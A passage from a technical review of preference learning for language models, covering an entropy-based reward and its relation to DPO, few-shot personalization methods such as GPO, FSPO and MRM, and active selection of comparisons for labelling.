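The idea that forks matter has solid experimental support. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy over more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "because" were typical of the high-entropy tokens, while the low-entropy tokens mostly completed words or formulas already begun.

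They then used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with known answers, but updated them using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher on two maths competitions than when it was trained on all tokens. Training on only the other 80% made performance markedly worse. When the model was solving problems, making its choices at forks more random also improved performance, and making them less random reduced it.

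These results show that forks are a good place to learn and explore. GEM relies on a different claim, that among several chains for the same prompt, the one with more uncertain forks is better. In the training experiments of Wang and colleagues, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and entropy only determined which tokens to update, so a chain with very uncertain forks received no reward if its answer was wrong.

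Other evidence links uncertainty within a chain to mistakes. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated low-confidence tokens such as "wait" and "think again" disrupt the reasoning and lead to later errors. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) associates stretches of high entropy with cycles of hesitation and self-correction that don't advance the solution. Both views can be right if brief uncertainty helps and prolonged uncertainty harms. Fu and colleagues average confidence over windows of up to 2,048 tokens, and ten forks with an entropy of 1.4 would add less than 0.01 to the average entropy of a window that long. GEM's formula can't distinguish brief from prolonged uncertainty because it takes the $m$ most uncertain tokens wherever they are, so ten scattered decisions and ten hesitations in a row get the same score.

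The fork term can also favour long answers. If $m$ is fixed at ten, for example, the term covers the most uncertain 10% of tokens in a 100-token chain but only the most uncertain 1% in a 1,000-token chain. The longer chain has more chances to contain extreme values, even if its reasoning is no better. Zhao and colleagues mention that a percentile could replace the fixed number, which would largely remove this effect, but they don't say which they used.

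Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that this kind of effect can overwhelm the signal. She sampled 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems from a small reasoning model and examined a related score, the lowest confidence in any window of 2,048 tokens. On competition problems, a correct chain had a better score than an incorrect one 58.5% of the time, but it was shorter 71.5% of the time. After adjusting for length, the confidence score did no better than chance. Wrong chains also contained slightly more words such as "wait". If the same held for GEM's model, a fork term with a fixed $m$ would tend to reward the wrong chains. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally writes much shorter chains than the model Mallappa tested, so the size of the effect in GEM is unknown.

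### Confident endings that are wrong

The final-entropy term has better support, at least in maths. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings and let those vote on the answer. With this filter, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 83.9% of the problems from one competition, compared with 69.6% when all chains voted. But the same filter lowered the score of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on very few chains is risky if the model is biased towards a wrong answer.

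A chain of thought can also make the model confident in its final answer. If the reasoning already states that a total is 42, the model will be nearly certain of the tokens "42" in the final answer, even if the calculation was wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes this effect in models that answer questions about images. Confidence in the eventual answer tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even among wrong answers. In one test, the model reasoned and answered repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and its apparent confidence became almost perfect after a single round. For GEM, this implies that final entropy may be low for nearly every chain that reaches a conclusion, and would then mainly separate finished chains from unfinished ones.

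Outside maths, it isn't always clear which tokens are the final answer. Much ordinary preference data consists of answers with no line that states a result, such as a letter to a landlord. If GEM took the last few tokens of that letter, it might measure the model's certainty about the sign-off.

Zhao and colleagues claim that their score guards against confident errors, and give the example of whether the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. A baseline model answers yes and scores 0.22. Their own model considers the evidence, answers no and scores 0.67. They explain that the score penalizes the baseline answer twice, for showing no uncertainty before its conclusion and for high confidence in a false conclusion.

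The formula supports only the first of these penalties. A confident ending has low final entropy, which raises $S$ whether the conclusion is true or false, because no term measures accuracy. A chain could discuss the withdrawn study behind the vaccine scare, have high entropy where it weighs the later evidence, and then firmly conclude that the vaccine causes autism. With a fork entropy of 1.4 and a final entropy of 0.1, it would score 0.60 in the earlier example, the same as a correct chain with those values.

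The reported 0.22 is also puzzling. Zhao and colleagues describe the baseline's uncertainty along the way as zero, and the formula can't give more than zero without fork entropy. They may have rescaled the scores, or the answer may have had some fork entropy. In their other example, an answer that explains step by step why the sky is blue scores 0.72, while two short sentences score 0.31, and all five human judges agree with that order. The better answer is much longer, so the example doesn't show whether the score measures reasoning or length.

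### A second reward and the comparison with DPO

Zhao and colleagues also give SEGA a different reward, the log-probability of the whole answer times a constant:

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

They say that with this reward and two candidates, SEGA becomes DPO. Working through the case of $k=2$ shows that it doesn't. Let $g$ be the lead of the first candidate in log-probability:

$$g = \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid x)$$

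The mean reward lies halfway between the two rewards, so the advantages are $A_1 = \beta g/2$ and $A_2 = -\beta g/2$. Putting them into SEGA's loss gives

$$L = -A_1 \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x) - A_2 \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid x) = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,g^2$$

Training lowers this loss by making $g^2$ larger. If the first candidate is already ahead, its lead grows, and if it is behind, it falls further behind. With the advantages held fixed during each step, as is usual in such methods, the update directions of SEGA and DPO are

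$$\text{SEGA:}\quad \frac{\beta g}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla_\theta\, g_{w}$$

In the DPO expression, $g_w$ is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and $h$ is how much that lead has grown since training began, equal to $d(x,y_w)-d(x,y_l)$ in the DPO loss. The factor multiplying each gradient scales the update. In DPO this factor is always positive, so the update always favours the answer labelled as preferred, and it shrinks as $h$ grows. In SEGA the factor's sign depends on which answer is ahead, and its size grows with the gap between them.

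Suppose the model initially gives letter B a lead of 4 in log-probability, which makes it about 55 times as likely as letter A, and the tenant chose A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are as follows, where a positive number is a push towards A:

| Lead of letter A | SEGA | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −0.40 | 0.060 |
| −4 (start) | −0.20 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.008 |

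SEGA starts by pushing the model towards the letter that the tenant rejected, and pushes harder as that letter's lead grows. DPO pushes the model towards A from the start and nearly stops once A has gained a lot on the other letter. The two methods push the model in the same direction only if the initial fine-tuning has already made A the more likely letter.

Using the entropy score $S$ as the reward doesn't produce DPO either. Training then pushes towards the higher-scoring chain with strength $(S_1 - S_2)/2$. For a given pair of scores, this strength stays the same however far that chain is already ahead. DPO's factor, which Rafailov and colleagues found important for stable training, prevents the push from continuing without limit.

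The two rewards also conflict with each other. If the model samples a token from its own probabilities $P_t$, the average log-probability of that token is

$$\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v) = -H_t$$

A fork with an entropy of 1.39, such as a choice among four equally likely tokens, lowers the log-probability by 1.39 on average, but it can raise $S$. The log-probability reward also tends to favour short answers, because each further token adds zero or a negative number, while the fork term with a fixed $m$ tends to favour long ones. Zhao and colleagues don't say explicitly that they used $S$ in their experiments, but their ablations, which remove one entropy term at a time, suggest that they did.

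With the log-probability reward, the average reward of a policy equals $-\beta$ times the entropy of its distribution over whole answers. This average is highest when the policy gives each prompt one fixed answer, whether that answer is good or bad. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term "sharpening" for the shift towards answers a model already favours. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that sharpening helps when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly otherwise.

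RLHF and DPO limit such drift by tying the policy to a reference model. SEGA does not do this, which Zhao and colleagues present as a simplification. In their experiments, the main limit on drift was when they stopped training, which they decided using labelled comparisons. Someone with only a few dozen labels would have very little evidence for that decision.

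## Learning from other people's preferences first

A model can learn from other people's labels which preferences tend to go together. The tenant is probably not the only person who wants dates and a deadline in a letter. If most people who want these also want every step in a recipe, the model can guess that the tenant does too.

The usual technique is meta-learning. For each person in the training data, the model receives a few of that person's comparisons and predicts the others, and training reduces its errors. After training on many people, the model should be able to predict a new person's preferences from a few comparisons.

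### Three comparisons and three types of user

Suppose earlier data has revealed three types of user: 50% like warm answers, 30% short ones and 20% thorough ones. The tenant makes three choices, and the data gives the probability that each type would have chosen the same way:

| The tenant's choice | Warm | Short | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A over letter B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A correct train time over a wrong one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
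| A recipe with every step over a chatty summary | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the current weight of each type by the probability of the choice, then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(k \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(k)\,P(\text{choice} \mid k)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(\text{choice} \mid j)}$$

For the first choice, the products are $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ and $0.2\times0.9=0.18$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.39, gives the second row below:

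| | Warm | Short | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After the letters | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| After the train times | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| After the recipes | 15% | 12% | 73% |

The prediction for a new pair is the average of the three types' probabilities, using these weights. If the types split over the new pair as they did over the letters, the chance that the tenant picks the detailed answer has risen from 39% to 72%.

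The second choice changed nothing because all three types agree about it. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, calculate how much such agreement costs. They assume two equally common types, one that always picks the more helpful answer and one that always picks the more honest answer. After a single random comparison, the best possible guess about a user's type is wrong with probability

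$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty. At $\rho=-1$ the types disagree about every pair, so one choice identifies the user. The error is 25% with no correlation, 37% at $\rho=0.7$ and 50% at $\rho=1$. Since helpful answers are often honest too, many real comparisons reveal little about the person who made them. MPG-DPO avoids this waste by asking only about unresolved trade-offs.

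### Four designs

In the example, the tenant belongs to one of three known types. The following methods learn the pattern from data and can also place people between types.

**Group Preference Optimization (GPO).** Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) worked with opinion surveys. A language model turns each question and possible answer into a vector. A separate transformer, trained on many groups, receives some of these vectors with the share of a group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for the remaining questions. For a new group, it takes that group's known answers as context, and no weights change. Its predictions can then rank the language model's answers or serve as a reward.

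**Neural processes.** Kobalczyk and colleagues condense a user's $N$ comparisons into one vector $z$, which then influences the score of every answer $y$:

$$z = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1(y_j^w, y_j^l)\right), \qquad r(y) = g(y, z)$$

The networks $h_1$, $h_2$ and $g$ are trained in advance on data from other users, and the newcomer's comparisons determine only $z$. Because of the averaging, the order of the comparisons doesn't matter and their number can vary. The same approach works in a policy, where $z$ rescales and shifts the language model's activations so that it writes differently for different people.

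*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a user's comparisons into the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the choices of simulated users with a variant of DPO. The model receives four or eight of a user's comparisons and a new question, and learns to favour the answer that user prefers. In an extended version, it first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Training rewards descriptions close to the simulated user's true profile.

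In one example, the true profile described a 53-year-old travel blogger who valued well-being and new experiences and liked dark humour. The model described someone who valued experiences, personal growth and nature. This matched part of the profile but left out the blog and the humour.

**Meta Reward Modeling (MRM).** Cai and colleagues give each user a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share. They use two such functions, so only two weights differ from person to person. A newcomer starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes a step that reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ on their own comparisons:

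$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y), \qquad w_u = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

The base functions $\phi_k$ and the starting weights $w_0$ are learned from other people's data. For each known user, training takes such a step on 10% of their comparisons and uses the error on the other 90% to improve $\phi_k$ and $w_0$. This favours a starting point from which one step works well, even if another would give better predictions without the step.

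### Results with real and simulated users

The table shows results for groups or users absent from the training data. The second MRM figure in each row comes from a version built on Skywork-Reward-V2. The first figure is the fairer comparison, because most of the other methods used the older V1.

| Method | Data from each newcomer | Dataset | Users | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 15 or 20 survey questions | OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA | Real: 22 US groups, 14 countries | Language model trained to use the same examples | Match with the group's answers 7.1% and 8.4% better |
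| Neural processes | Up to 10 comparisons | UltraFeedback | Simulated | One reward model for everyone, 50% accuracy | Close to separate models for each type |
| FSPO | 8 comparisons | Roleplay, general questions | Simulated | Llama 3.2 3B before training | Win rate 82.6%, or 90.3% with descriptions |
| FSPO | 9 comparisons | General questions | Real: 50 people | Llama 3.2 3B before training | Win rate 68.2% |
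| MRM | About three conversations | PRISM | Real: 1,287 people, half of them new | One Bradley–Terry model, 64.2% accuracy | 64.9% or 65.2% |
| MRM | 50 comparisons | Reddit summaries | Real: 40 annotators, half of them new | One Bradley–Terry model, 67.8% accuracy | 69.0% or 69.6% |

GPO's 15 or 20 examples contain more information than the same number of personal choices, because each summarizes the answers of a whole group. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals, using 12 of each person's survey answers to predict 18 others, and it beat the other methods across 15 topics. But the surveys were multiple-choice, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers need separate tests. On the PRISM conversations, Cai and colleagues found that GPO predicted new users' choices with 64.2% accuracy, no better than the single Bradley–Terry model.

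The 50% baseline for neural processes follows from the design of the test. Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated users who cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty, and kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction is wrong half the time. The more informative result is that ten comparisons brought the shared model close to models trained separately for each type. Accuracy fell when the ten comparisons included pairs on which the types agreed. The policy test measured how well the policy's probabilities ranked existing answers, not whether users would like what it wrote.

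FSPO's result with simulated users should also be compared with ordinary preference training that ignored individual users, which already achieved a 72.4% win rate against the original model. The user's eight comparisons added about ten points, and the written description added almost eight more. This brought FSPO close to the 90.9% that the original model reached when its prompt contained the user's true profile. With only one, two or four comparisons, FSPO scored 65.7%, 69.3% and 72.1%, no better than training that ignored the user.

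The human study had no such baseline. Participants preferred FSPO's answers over the original model's in 68.2% of cases, and over those of a model trained only to imitate preferred answers in 72.3%. Singh and colleagues matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints, so these don't explain the preference. But some of the 68.2% may reflect general improvement from preference training rather than personalization. Showing participants answers based on someone else's nine comparisons would separate the two effects.

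All of MRM's tests used real people's choices, and its gains were small. The older Skywork reward model was 62.6% accurate on the Reddit summaries before any further training. Training one Bradley–Terry model on the annotators' comparisons raised accuracy to 67.8%, and MRM's personalization added another 1.2 points. On PRISM, personalization added 0.7 points. Fitting each person's weights without meta-learning gave 63.1% accuracy on PRISM, which was worse than a model that ignored who the person was.

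The small size of the personal adjustment may be part of the reason. Cai and colleagues report a single step with Adam, a common training algorithm. In its standard form, Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 on PRISM. The data determines only whether each weight goes up or down. With two weights, every newcomer would end up in one of about four positions, all close to the start.

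### The labels that other people supply

These methods need only a few comparisons from each new user, but training them takes many more. FSPO's datasets contain 1.378 million examples across three tasks, including test data. The general questions account for 362,000 training and validation examples. When Singh and colleagues used only 10% of the preference data for each user, the win rate fell from 82.6% to 70.1%, slightly below that of ordinary preference training on the full data.

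They reply that language models can produce these labels cheaply, and that no large public dataset of real users' preferences suits the purpose. A developer with no users yet could start with synthetic data and add real users' choices as they arrive. This reduces the need for human labels in the same way as self-labelling.

MRM can learn from far fewer personal labels. On the Reddit data, its training set had 100 comparisons from each of about 20 known annotators, or about 2,000 in total. However, it represented answers with vectors from a Skywork reward model, the V2 version of which was trained on 26 million preference pairs.

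### People who fit no known type

The example with three types also shows what happens to unusual users. Suppose a tenant likes letters that threaten legal action, which the warm, short and thorough types choose with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. After the tenant has chosen three such letters, Bayes' rule gives a weight of 79% to the short type, which is the most likely to choose threatening letters but still usually rejects them. The predicted chance that the tenant will choose a fourth is only 27%, and no number of further choices can raise it above 30%.

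More flexible methods can fit a wider range of preferences, but they depend on whose preferences they learned from. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested users whose preferences combined helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in any mixture, and more comparisons improved accuracy across the whole range of mixtures. A preference for legal threats would fall outside that range. Zhao and colleagues found that GPO improved with more training groups, which suggests that variety among those groups helps.

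Cai and colleagues address the problem by giving more weight in training to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after adjusting to them. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, and for all new users from 64.5% to 64.9%. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The low scores of the worst-served users may also be partly due to chance. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had six test comparisons, it would get two or fewer right for about 12% of people. The worst tenth would then look badly served even if nobody had unusual tastes.

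Synthetic users could have a narrower range of preferences than real people if they reflect a language model's stereotypes. Singh and colleagues reply that their procedure introduces random preferences. When a profile doesn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a sentence to the profile that would explain it. A profile can therefore combine details that the model wouldn't have combined by itself. But language models wrote both answers, so this step can't add a preference that neither answer reflects.

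### Simulated users who never change their minds

The same procedure makes simulated users very consistent. It reduced the average entropy of their choices from 0.64 to 0.13. A user with an entropy of 0.64 picks the same answer about two times in three when asked repeatedly, while a user with an entropy of 0.13 does so about 97 times in 100. Singh and colleagues also removed pairs for which the simulated choice depended on the order of the answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues' users were perfectly consistent by construction.

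A few labels are more informative when users choose consistently. In the three-type example, if thorough users always chose letter A and the others never did, the first comparison alone would show whether the tenant is a thorough user. Real people misread answers, change their minds and choose arbitrarily between similar answers, so a method tuned on more consistent simulated users may give too much weight to a single choice.

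Singh and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for learning, because contradictory profiles and labels hide the pattern the model is supposed to find. They cite the human study as evidence that the result carries over to real users. It does so in part. Against the same original model, the win rate was 82.6% with simulated users and 68.2% with real ones. Inconsistency may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also differed in who judged the answers. For the simulated users, GPT-4o judged them with the users' profiles in view.

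Singh and colleagues also report a much larger advantage on PRISM, where FSPO predicted real people's choices with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for preference training that ignored the user. None of the methods Cai and colleagues tested on PRISM exceeded about 65%. The two studies used different set-ups, and Singh and colleagues describe theirs only briefly and don't say how many comparisons each person supplied. Until someone tests both methods on the same data split, the smaller gains Cai and colleagues found are the safer estimate, because they come from 20 repeated splits and a direct comparison with seven other approaches.

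## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Asking the tenant to choose between a correct and an incorrect train time revealed nothing about their tastes. Active preference learning tries to avoid such questions. The system estimates how much it would learn from each answer, then requests labels for comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain. Supporters argue that the model learns little from most randomly drawn comparisons, so a much smaller set of well-chosen ones could replace them.

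### How much one comparison can reveal

If a model gives one of two answers a probability $p$ of being preferred, the person's choice carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A comparison predicted at 50% carries one bit and a comparison predicted at 95% about 0.29 bits, so 20 comparisons of the second kind carry less than six of the first.

These figures are upper limits. A prediction can be close to 50% because the model doesn't yet know what the person wants, or because the person hardly cares and chooses almost at random. A label helps only in the first case. To find the useful part, subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the model already knew the person's type:

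$$I = H(\bar p) - \sum_k w_k H(p_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the current weight of type $k$, $p_k$ is the probability that this type picks the first answer, and $\bar p$ is the weighted average of these probabilities. The table applies the formula to the three user types from the tenant example, with their starting weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. It also adds a new pair of jokes, which all three types find equally funny.

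| Comparison | Predicted chance of first answer | Bits in the choice | Bits of noise | Bits about the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or letter B | 39% | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Full recipe or chatty summary | 38% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Correct or wrong train time | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Two equally funny jokes | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Always picking the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50% would mean asking about the jokes first and learning nothing, because they are a noisy near-tie. A better rule is to pick comparisons on which several plausible explanations of the person's choices give different, confident predictions.

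A large reward model has no list of user types to compare, so researchers train an ensemble instead. An ensemble is a group of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. The members tend to disagree where the labels don't settle a question.

### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, built its whole training procedure around such an ensemble. The team started with Gemma 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt. To simulate the choices, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both answers and drew one at random according to the Bradley–Terry model.

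Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the outcome for each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt.
3. For each prompt, the system requests a label on the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most across the ensemble.
4. The reward model and the ensemble learn from the 64 choices.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's judgements of these answers, and of answers to 64 further prompts that receive no labels.

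Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to that of a second network with fixed random weights. The fixed weights differ between members, so their predictions still differ on answers unlike those already labelled. All members use the main model's representation of the text, so the ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5%.

Measuring variance avoids the problem with the jokes. The variance is 0.20 if half the members give the first answer a 95% chance and half give it 5%, but zero if all give it 50%. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

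Updating the policy and the reward model together caused a different difficulty. In earlier versions of online training, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. For an answer $y$ compared with $y'$, the reward part of the policy update is

$$\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

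Suppose the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the factor in front of the gradient is 0.20 for $y$ and −0.20 for $y'$. If $\epsilon = 0.05$, they become 0.25 and −0.15. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also helped, but less than the nudge did. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine which other text becomes more likely, and the nudge weakens the updates that do this lowering.

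With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The widely quoted 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation in which a million labels would match a billion used offline, 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment had. The two pairs of figures imply that the number of labels needed offline grows as about the 2.2 power of the number used by the new method. If the exponent were 1.8, the projected gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

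The same simulator supplied the choices and measured the win rates, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results carry over to people because a simulator much larger than the policy makes complex enough choices, but they haven't yet tested this with human labellers. Even 20,000 labels is nearly seven times the largest dataset that counts as few-shot in this report.

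### Online training or better questions?

The tenfold gain combines two changes, because the full method trains online and also selects its questions. Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the answers | When the policy is updated | Pair that receives a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Policy renewed every 25,600 labels | At each renewal, from the start | Random |
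| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 answers at random |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Pair with the most ensemble disagreement |

Offline training uses comparisons between the initial model's answers, even after the policy produces better ones. Only the difference between the last two rows measures the benefit of choosing the question.

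Asghari and colleagues plot all four procedures separately, and the three alternatives do much better than offline training, so part of the saving would remain even if the pairs were chosen at random. But the tenfold figure applies to the information-directed version, and they give no figure for online training alone. They put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

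### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection, using online DPO for both. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5, and included Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

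Their active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average negative log-probability of the model's answers. From those prompts, it selects the answer pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. A win rate above 50% means that the judge preferred the trained model to the same model before online training. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether training damaged other abilities.

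These results, averaged over three runs, show how much the outcome varied:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Benchmark change, random (points) | Benchmark change, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
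| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It was ahead in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. The active rule also made each cycle of labelling and training take 181 seconds instead of 9. That extra time is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels. If a doctor has to compare the answers, three extra minutes of computing per cycle hardly matter, but the active rule would still have to choose more useful comparisons than random selection does.

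The active rule's clearest advantage was on harmlessness with Gemma-2B, where it prevented large losses of general ability. The spread between the three runs that used random selection suggests that one collapsed and the others lost much less. Oh and colleagues see the rule as a possible way to stabilize fragile models. The last two rows of the table weaken that conclusion, because active selection didn't prevent losses on the instruction task and did much worse than random selection with Llama-3.2-3B.

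The win rate can hide such damage. With the weak DeBERTa judge, Oh and colleagues report win rates above 90% alongside benchmark losses of more than ten points. None of their three-run averages shows both, so they are probably describing individual runs. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 steps, yet the win rate exceeded 70%. This is over-optimization, and choosing different pairs doesn't correct a judge that scores empty answers too highly.

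### Why the two studies disagree

The baselines explain part of the difference. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold gain against offline training, while Oh and colleagues' random baseline already trains online. The two results could both be correct if online training produces most of that tenfold gain.

The measures of uncertainty also differ. Asghari and colleagues look for disagreement within an ensemble. Oh and colleagues use a single policy and favour pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. The policy predicts the outcomes of these comparisons most confidently, so they should be the least informative by the entropy formula. Papers also describe this rule inconsistently. *CoAct* (2026) cites the same 2024 work by Muldrew and colleagues for a rule that takes the pairs with the *lowest* certainty.

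Comparing a good answer with a bad one may reveal little about a person's taste, but it still gives the policy a clear example of what to write and what to avoid. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduces two selection rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. It reports results at least as good as those of fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The most useful pairs for fitting a reward model may therefore differ from the most useful pairs for training a policy directly.

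An informative label can have a larger effect with a reward model than with DPO. DPO trains only on the labelled pairs, whereas a reward model can apply what it learned from one label to many unlabelled answers, as in the fifth step of the DeepMind procedure. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, the results were somewhat better than with offline RLHF but much worse than with their online method.

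Scale may matter too. The DeepMind experiment used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts. Oh and colleagues used smaller models, updated only a small set of added weights, and drew on 10,000 examples per task. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already know so much that random pairs of their own answers are informative enough. Zhang and colleagues' tests of MPG-DPO are consistent with this, since an active-learning rule added at most 0.2 points to online DPO's win rate. But the same explanation would apply to the Gemma model, so it can't explain the disagreement by itself. A direct test would use the same model and reward model to compare choosing pairs at random, by large differences and by ensemble disagreement.

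### Sending only disputed prompts to the annotator

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, come closer to such a test. Their method also decides which *prompts* deserve a label. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 reward models in an ensemble votes for its favourite. If $v_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$, the vote entropy is

$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_j v_j \log v_j$$

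The score is zero when all 20 members agree and 0.69, with natural logarithms, when they split evenly between two answers. In each batch of 128 prompts, AERO finds the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones. Prompts above the threshold go to the annotator. For each of the others, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These labels are used to train the policy but never the ensemble, so the ensemble isn't trained on its own errors.

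AERO also removes near-ties. It calculates the entropy of each member's prediction for a pair and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6 nats (0.87 bits). A member's entropy is above that limit when it gives the first answer a probability between 29% and 71%. AERO keeps a pair if half the members predict 95% and half predict 5%, because each member is confident.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of requested labels in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that uses an ensemble to choose pairs but not prompts.

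| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat SEA with about a third fewer labels. But on Arena-Hard, after the style adjustment, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% with AERO, 17.7% with online DPO and 17.0% before either was applied. These differences are too small to separate the methods.

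The best evidence for choosing the questions comes from a control on the 1-billion-parameter model, in which Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the annotator but picked them at random and changed nothing else. AERO had a higher average win rate than this control at every label budget they compared, and did better overall in all three paired runs. It used about 160 GPU-hours for three runs, against 67 for online DPO, which is a far smaller increase than in Oh and colleagues' study.

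The automatic threshold still used more labels than necessary. In a single run that sent only the most disputed 15% of prompts to the annotator, the model reached a 66.2% win rate against its initial version after 10,400 labels, while AERO reached about 64% with 27,000. The 15% version was already at 57.8% after 2,800 labels.

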